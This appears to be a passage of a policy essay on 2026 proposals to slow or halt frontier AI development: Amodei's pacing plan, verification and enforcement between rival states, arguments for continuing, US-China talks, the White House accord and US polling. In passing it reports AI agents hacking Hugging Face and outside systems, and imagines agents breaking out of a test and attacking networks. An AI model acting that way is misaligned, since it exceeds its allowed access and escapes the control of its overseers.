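Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI development was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind, and he gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own next generation. The second is that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned systems might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

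He thinks an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan for gaining that time has three steps, which governments and companies could take in a different order.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
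2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult without government help.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that those governments comply.

Only the last two steps depend on what others do. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and evaluators have since begun work there.

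Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The technology critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair criticism of the voluntary version, in which evaluators can tell the public that a company has broken its word but have no legal power to make it stop a training run.

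The second step could work without China for a while. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead": whoever is ahead uses some of the advantage to improve safety. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a slowdown limited to democracies would use up the lead in about a year.

He therefore wants to slow China down as well, by keeping and tightening controls on chip exports. In a separate paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that such controls could help give democracies a "commanding lead". But the third step requires China to cooperate with the country that is trying to hold it back. A longer lead gives American companies more time to be careful and American diplomats something to trade, but it also gives Chinese officials reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would keep China in second place.

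The plan also assumes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this assumption "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks how a small advantage in model quality would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If such an advantage would not lead to domination, the United States could accept much weaker evidence about what China was doing before slowing down.

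### How a speed limit differs from a halt

In Part 2 of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei rejects a halt for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. He writes that if Anthropic ever lost that last belief, it would stop. He proposes a five-part law for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

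- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a model's release or its further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

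Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. It is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on its successor.

The company in the earlier example is halfway through its training run. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would have to stop at the compute threshold. Under Amodei's proposal, it could finish the run and sell the model if the model passed its tests. For the next two or three months, it could not use the model for research on more capable ones, but its staff could continue that research using older models.

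Amodei's capability thresholds come closest to a halt. If no company could show that its safety measures were good enough for the next level, each would have to stop there until it could. Unlike a halt, which would stop companies until the government was satisfied, the thresholds would let them continue until they reached a point where they could not satisfy it. Much would depend on how strict the standard was and who wrote it.

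Anthropic has begun a milder version on its own. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future ones. It has postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and it is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial", since American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

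The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait. He supposes that developers will lose control after six more generations of models and that progress stops completely during each wait. Anthropic's waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days in total, while the proposed legal waiting period would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both figures are upper limits, because research with older models would continue. The law might therefore achieve a good part of what Amodei wants, but Anthropic's own experiment cannot.

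### Why it is harder to agree on starting again

A halt only has to stop further progress, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting". A more ambitious agreement would also let researchers work on safety in the meantime and would approve further steps, which he calls "green-lighting", once they were safe. Amodei's thresholds would do this inside one country, where a government agency can inspect a company's models without revealing its secrets.

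Approving new models is much harder between rivals. Arland's inspectors can check that Corvia has stopped training by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without learning how Corvia builds its models. To decide whether Corvia's next model is safe to train, they would need to examine the model and probably the methods behind it, which Arland could then copy. Carlsmith thinks it would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to set up an international body that could approve new models without its members sharing their algorithms and other secrets. Governments would lose less by sharing these secrets if spies were already stealing them easily. If spies were not, he expects it would be especially hard to persuade governments to share them.

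A halt leaves both countries roughly where they were, but approving Corvia's next model might put Corvia ahead. Arland would therefore have a reason to find the model unsafe whatever the tests showed. The two countries could avoid this by building the model together, but Carlsmith worries that joint control of the most powerful AI would concentrate power in very few hands.

MIRI's draft treaty mostly secures a halt first and leaves the rest for later. Carlsmith accepts that this may be the best anyone can manage at first, but he doubts that a pure halt could last for decades. Too many countries could eventually build dangerous AI, and a new leader could withdraw from the agreement. Inspectors also cannot easily monitor research into better algorithms, and those algorithms would make any hidden chips more useful. Governments might therefore need a way to approve safe progress sooner than they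 expected.

Carlsmith also thinks that supporters of a halt sometimes demand too much before ending it. Delay does harm if safe superintelligence would cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. On this reasoning, a halt should end when further delay no longer reduces the risk enough, which could happen well before the "broad scientific consensus" that the Future of Life Institute asks for.

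### A cap on new data centers

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger (2026) proposes a much cruder limit that avoids most of these difficulties. The United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data center capacity each could build. Nobody would have to define superintelligence or look inside a model. Wenger reasons that the next stage of the race depends on enormous additions of computing power, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly.

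He bases the checks on those used for nuclear non-proliferation. Governments would declare their gigawatt-scale data centers, as they now declare nuclear sites, and satellites could look for undeclared ones by their size and heat. Inspectors would track processors and memory chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material. They would also visit declared sites and could demand access at short notice if they suspected cheating.

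Wenger thinks the companies would benefit too. Their customers are years behind in using what current models can do, yet each company has to keep spending on data centers because its rivals do. A cap would let revenue catch up. He admits that a cap would probably make the stock market fall, but he prefers a managed fall now to a worse one later. Other countries could join and build more large data centers to serve their own people.

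Power capacity in gigawatts is a good measure of the race between the largest companies. If a 2023-era chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a one-gigawatt site could run some 700,000 of them and, at the speed assumed earlier, perform 10²⁵ operations in about ten hours. But power capacity is almost useless for detecting a small covert project like Corvia's, whose three thousand chips would draw about four megawatts, less than half a percent of a gigawatt.

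Existing data centers could also keep training models under the cap. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, after two years a company could get results from the same hardware that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Wenger's cap would therefore slow development without stopping it, and it would have to fall over time, like the draft treaty's limits. Its main advantage is that states could start with it while they worked on more precise controls.

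### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the reported filing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, came days before *When AI builds itself*. The company's shares were trading publicly by late November.

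A leading company can profit from a coordinated slowdown. If everyone's progress slows equally, the leader stays ahead, and a large company can afford compulsory audits more easily than a newcomer can. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf agrees with him that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

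Anthropic can answer that delaying a model and moving senior researchers to safety work cost it money. But Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced these steps. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors saw the steps as a painful sacrifice.

The conflict of interest is real, but it does not make the argument wrong. Scher and colleagues, who sell no AI, describe the same trap. Because of the conflict, though, companies should not write or enforce the limits themselves. Amodei partly accepts this by asking for compulsory rules. He also says, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that American states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over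 harm it causes. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for these provisions.

### Whether anyone can meet the condition

A promise to stop once others verifiably do so requires no action if verification never becomes possible. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori points to a post that he and his ControlAI colleagues titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". He argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* lists four major obstacles to AI arms control that Anthropic acknowledges. One is that earlier inspection systems took decades to build, and Anthropic says the world does not have that long.

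Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt it unless his competitors do too. Häggström objects on moral grounds, because he thinks anyone who may be about to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Whether he is right depends partly on what Anthropic would achieve by stopping alone. If a less careful company took its place within months, stopping might save nobody, though it could still persuade the public and other governments that the danger was serious.

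Supporters of conditional restraint have a better reply, that the condition can be met in stages. As in the stag hunt example, a government may need only reasonable confidence that its rival has stopped. It can also match the size of its concession to the quality of the checks, starting with a cap on new data centers and agreeing to stricter limits as inspections improve. A rival that cheated early would then gain only a little.

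Some people think the United States does not need the condition yet. An essay titled *America First* considers whether the country could control the pace of AI development alone, since it is the only one that can produce a frontier model. The United States could do so for as long as its lead lasts, and Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than a year. That would be long enough for his 90-day waiting period, at least once or twice, but not for an open-ended halt.

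For now the objection is largely correct. Amodei welcomes American steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not let either country inspect the other's data centers. Both governments have also been dismissive of pacing. Anthropic has not said how good the checks would have to be before it stopped, or what it would do if they were not ready in time. Unless Anthropic and its rivals settle those two points, a company waiting for verification will train almost as many models as one that never intended to stop.

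## The case for carrying on

Some opponents of a halt think governments could not make it work. Others think it would do more harm than good even if every country obeyed. Many people believe both. Reliable inspections might persuade someone who thinks a halt is unworkable, but not someone who thinks it would do harm.

The Internet Governance Project, an American research group that studies internet policy, holds both views and also doubts the danger, disputing that self-improving AI would become an all-powerful autonomous system. Replying in June 2026 to Anthropic's call for the option of a pause, it pointed out that humans still existed three years after the first open letter and that unemployment was only 4.3 percent. This is weak evidence, because the letter's signers were mainly worried about systems that nobody had built yet. The group also wrote that most people who once predicted extinction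 had retreated to predicting the loss of all jobs, though Miotti and Soares were still warning of extinction that September.

### Why a halt might not work

Anthropic itself supplied much of the case that a halt would be hard to arrange. Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security, identified four obstacles in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Two are that inspection systems take time to build and that training runs are easy to hide. Checks would also have to cover every serious developer in the world, so that nobody could secretly use the slowdown to get ahead. Finally, they would need the cooperation of the companies that design and make AI chips, whose total computing capacity has more than quadrupled every year since 2022.

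Goldstein also raises China, which Anthropic's analysis never mentions. He thinks a worldwide pause cannot happen without China, and that China is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American lead. He still wants governments and companies to try to act collectively, so his list is a warning to supporters of restraint rather than an argument for giving up.

The growth in chips may even help inspectors. If computing capacity quadruples in a year, chips less than a year old make up three quarters of the total by year's end. Inspectors who began recording sales today would soon know where most of the world's AI computing power was. But older chips would be harder to trace, and Corvia's covert project needs only three thousand of them.

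The Internet Governance Project thinks the deeper problem is trust. In an article for the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, it argued that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India were unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, or to open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors. The group once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It recalls that people knew what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it.

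Supporters of restraint can reply that a halt offers governments more than an organization that exposes cyberattacks did. States that carry out cyberattacks gain little from such an organization, but a state that fears losing control of AI gains a great deal if its rivals stop. This argument would persuade only governments that share the fear, and as of December 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government was acting as if it feared AI more than it feared the other.

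### What happens when a great power cheats

Even if inspections work and Arland proves that Corvia has a covert project, complying governments would have no way to enforce the halt on a government "of sufficient size and power", according to the Internet Governance Project. They could fine a company or cut off a small country's chips, but they could hardly arrest Corvia's engineers, and bombing the weather center would be reckless if Corvia has nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty has this weakness too, because the United States and China would each have a veto on its Executive Council.

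The objection is correct about punishment, but great powers have made useful agreements without any means of punishing each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new missile, could not make Russia comply, and withdrew in 2019. By then the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for more than two decades.

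Countries usually keep such agreements because the other side could start again if they cheated. That threat would be serious with AI, provided the law-abiding country had kept its chips. Corvia's three thousand chips, running for a year before anyone found them, would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Arland could match that in less than two days at a single one-gigawatt data center. Corvia would also have had a year to improve its methods, and Arland would need longer to catch up on those, but a small project would still be a poor way to overtake a country with idle data centers.

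The threat is much weaker against a country that openly restarts all its own data centers. Both countries would then resume the race from roughly where they left off. So a halt between great powers could end at any time and can't be relied on to last for decades. It might still last a year or two, which Amodei says is all the time safety researchers need to greatly reduce the risk.

### What delay would cost

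People who would oppose even a perfectly enforced halt often start with medicine. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei made the case in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicting that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He still expects benefits on that scale, which is one reason he rejects a halt.

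A halt could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would have prevented just one in a hundred of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die for each year of delay. Most of them would already be ill or old, and they would be giving up their own chance of a cure to make everyone else safer.

Supporters of restraint can answer with Carlsmith's calculation that lowering the risk from AI by a percentage point or less would be enough to justify a year's delay. Anyone who puts the risk at zero will reject this calculation and see every year of delay as a loss. The argument about medicine therefore depends on how dangerous AI is.

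A halt also wouldn't have to stop all medical AI. The draft treaty makes exceptions for it, and doctors and biologists could still use existing general-purpose models. But the gains Amodei predicted depend on future general-purpose systems that can plan and run research themselves, and a halt would prevent those systems from being built.

The economic cost would come sooner. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors pay such prices for models that do not exist yet, so a halt would destroy much of that value, and some of the losses would fall on ordinary people's pensions. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn rather than what the public gains. The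 companies could keep selling their present models, and if Wenger is right that customers are years behind in using them, much of the benefit to the wider economy would still come.

Opponents also worry that a temporary halt might never end. Voters blame officials for an accident they allowed, but rarely for a cure that nobody discovered, so an official deciding whether to lift a halt has a strong incentive to wait. The Sanders–Casar bill is open to this criticism because its pause has no end date. Congress could address most of the criticism by making the pause expire after two years unless both houses voted to renew it.

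### Whether a halt would help authoritarian states

A treaty with the same terms for every country might still restrain democracies more than dictatorships. An American company that hid a training run would have to worry about reporters, courts, shareholders and engineers willing to report it. The Chinese government can silence most of their counterparts in China. If both countries signed and only the United States complied, China might gain better weapons, stronger cyberattacks and more effective tools for watching its own citizens.

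This is a very good argument against stopping alone for long. It is less convincing against a joint halt, because the United States is ahead. If both countries stopped where they are, China would give up its chance of catching up, and the American lead would last as long as the halt did.

Carrying on does not keep powerful AI away from dictators either. If the American lead stays at a year or less, Chinese companies can build next year whatever American companies can build this year, and the Chinese government can use it at home. Racing may preserve that lead, but it also improves every government's tools of repression. The remaining objection to a halt is the fear that China would cheat without anyone noticing, and its strength depends on how well a covert project can be hidden.

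### Surveillance and control of computing

The Internet Governance Project objects to a worldwide pause on moral as well as practical grounds. It argues that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". Together, its arguments imply that supporters of a halt must choose between a system that free societies would accept but that would be easy to evade, and one that would succeed but be oppressive.

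How oppressive a halt would be depends largely on how long it lasts. The draft treaty initially covers clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips, which few private individuals own. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a single chip could do after two and a half years what sixteen could do at the start, and a few years later inspectors would have reason to inspect gaming computers. The treaty's restrictions on research should slow this progress, but they would also have governments decide which ideas people may publish and teach.

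The group cites encryption as a historical example. In the 1970s the US government classified it as a weapon, then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption away from civilians so that its agencies could continue reading messages. Officials who controlled AI on safety grounds might likewise come to value that control for other reasons.

Supporters of a halt have a partial answer, because the monitoring they propose does not require reading anyone's messages. Inspectors would count chips and measure a building's electricity use. That is a reasonable defense of a short halt confined to large data centers, but it does not cover the restrictions on research, and it gets weaker each year the halt continues.

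They can also point out that governments are taking control of AI without any halt. The Internet Governance Project itself describes an early June 2026 executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to develop secret tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That same month, Goldstein writes, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. A race gives officials a constant reason to want control of AI, because they see it as the key to beating a rival.

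A halt would let a small number of officials decide who may build advanced AI, which worries Carlsmith, who favors restraint. Without a halt, the heads of about half a dozen companies make those decisions. People who fear concentrated power have reason to dislike both arrangements, and the better choice depends on whether voters and courts could hold the officials to account.

### How governments answered the calls to slow down

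Reporters in Ireland asked Trump about an AI slowdown on September 13, 2026, days after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for one. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), he answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. He said guardrails were possible, but that the people asking for them were "bringing up things that won't happen". He thus rejected a slowdown both because he did not believe in the danger and because he wanted to stay ahead of China, and better inspections would not address either reason.

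China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times published the remark on September 14, the day after Trump dismissed the proposal. The ministry was therefore attributing to the American government a plan that its president had just rejected.

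The Global Times also interviewed three researchers. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, made the fair point that Amodei wanted China to cooperate eventually while asking Washington to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also fairly observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

Each government suspected that a slowdown would help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give America one. They were partly objecting to different plans. An American pause without China would help China, as Trump feared. Amodei proposed a joint slowdown combined with tighter export controls, which would help the United States. Both complaints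 would be weaker against a joint halt that left the present chip rules alone, but no government has proposed one.

European governments have chosen regulation over a halt. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, but it cannot stop a training run in California or Shenzhen. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, a halt only in Europe would stop little frontier work, and European companies would fall further behind. Europe could probably influence a global halt most through the Netherlands, which decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines.

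### What the White House Accord requires

Trump's alternative to a slowdown is self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, a preference the September 29 accord puts in writing.

Despite its name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about AI in general and has no special rules for AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. The name follows an order Trump signed the same day, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

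The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Under the text, each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
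2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. None of the four layers limits a model's capabilities or requires a company to stop training if an auditor finds that its controls have failed. The government takes on no duties beyond the president's signature. The text's only comment on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. As Mascellino notes, Trump said AI firms should police themselves.

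The accord could still do some good. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. But the board would still be judging its own company under pressure from the same investors.

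Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei hopes a law will follow, while Sacks seems to think the accord is enough.

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to find a covert Chinese project if the United States and China ever agreed to stop AI development.

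### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on September 24, 2026. Bessent had worked on an AI hotline with Chinese officials the weekend before. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

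China's State Council published almost the same text, but its version calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". If the two governments could not publish the same name for the technology, they would find it much harder to agree on a legal definition of superintelligence or on which training runs to forbid.

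The commitments are small, and neither limits AI development. Officials have to attend meetings for the dialogue and have someone to call through the channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could explain that the attack was an accident before Beijing retaliated. A hotline would be useful whether or not anyone slows AI development, which is probably why two governments that both intend to carry on were able to agree to one.

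At the summit, Xi said that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" and that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Eight days after the meeting, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was refusing the wider cooperation that some had hoped the summit would begin.

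The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). That would extend a similar 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the commitment Bessent described, and a country could keep to it fully while continuing to train larger models.

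## Whether the public would approve, and whether approval would be enough

Neither the US nor the Chinese government plans to stop AI development, so people who want a halt are counting on voters to persuade their governments. American polls are somewhat encouraging for them, but the share of Americans who would stop the most advanced development ranges from 21 to 68 percent depending on the question. Large majorities have also voted for similar causes before without getting what they wanted.

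### What the pollsters asked

The highest figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill days after its sponsors announced it in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the bill's pause and ban, including 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans, while 25 percent opposed them. The article does not give the poll question's exact wording, and a summary that left out the bill's 20-year prison sentences would probably attract more support than one that included them.

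A year earlier, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which published the results three days before its Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30 percent chose "never". The other 34 percent or so would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable.

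Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and can outmaneuver human organizations. They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They then rated reasons for and against building such systems, from ending disease to human extinction. This gave people with no settled opinion a basis for answering, but it also means the 64 percent had just been thinking about extinction, which most voters rarely do.

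People who answer such questions one at a time can support conflicting policies. In the same survey, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 percent must have supported both.

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that wants stricter oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which amounts to a pause. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

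Voters who preferred the standards may have been just as worried as those who preferred the ban. The standards would have required companies to prevent AI from escaping human control or helping anyone make biological weapons. A voter who believed this would work had no reason to want a ban. But engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that a very capable system stays under control, so companies may be unable to meet the standards these voters preferred.

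The same voters agreed, by 82 percent to 8, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Read literally, that is a conditional ban, so at least 48 percent endorsed it while also preferring standards to a fairly similar ban. This is partly because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Researchers can correct for this by also asking about the opposite statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used this method, with separate questions on whether people support government regulation that slows AI development and whether they oppose it.

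In September 2026, after a well-publicized resignation from Anthropic and the company heads' calls for a slowdown, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options, 30 percent of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Twenty-eight percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 40 percent of Trump's preferred the main alternative, which was to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

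| Policy that would stop development | What people could choose instead | Poll | Share who would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sanders–Casar pause and ban | Opposing it | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% |
| An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Opposing it | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% |
| A ban on more powerful systems until proven safe | No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
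| An outright pause | Continuing for the benefits | Politico, September 2026 | 48% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, among other options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| A ban on more powerful systems until proven safe | Mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

About two thirds of Americans accept a halt when a poll offers no milder option, but only a fifth to a third choose it when strict rules or a slowdown are also options. A president who ordered a halt could truthfully say that most voters would tolerate it, but polls show much firmer support for Amodei's kind of law.

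The sponsors influenced these results mainly through the options they offered, and both results can be accurate. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, asked about one directly. The AI Policy Institute, which wants binding rules, included them among the choices and found that they had more support than any other option.

Two other poll figures often appear in arguments for a halt, although neither question mentioned a halt. One comes from a late-September AP-NORC poll, in which 64 percent of adults, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This is the soundest of the samples, because AP-NORC recruits its panel by random selection, whereas the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people had volunteered to join. But someone who thinks AI is developing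 too fast may only want it to slow down.

The other figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, in which Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and some may have cared more about the security of their personal data than about superintelligence. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep America ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

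### When the question mentions China

Opponents of a halt expect voters to reconsider once they hear that China would continue. A good experiment would tell a random half of respondents that China had verifiably stopped and the other half that it was continuing. None of these pollsters appears to have run one. The next best evidence comes from comparing polls that mention China in different ways, though their questions also differ in other respects.

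Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to manage the risks and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question included staying ahead as a reason for speed, but it did not include a warning that America might lose its lead by being careful. Three months later, the Napolitan News Service (2026) included that warning when it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent and strict rules for 33 percent, while 23 percent were not sure. Republicans were, if anything, slightly more worried than Democrats about limited regulation.

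Other polls about AI and competition with China have had mixed results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In an older survey by the conservative America's New Majority Project, more people chose the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI as the greater risk to American safety than chose rapid development at home.

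The Politico poll comes closest to the choice a president would face. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. If the public is evenly divided over slowing down at the cost of the lead, a complete halt on those terms would probably have only minority support.

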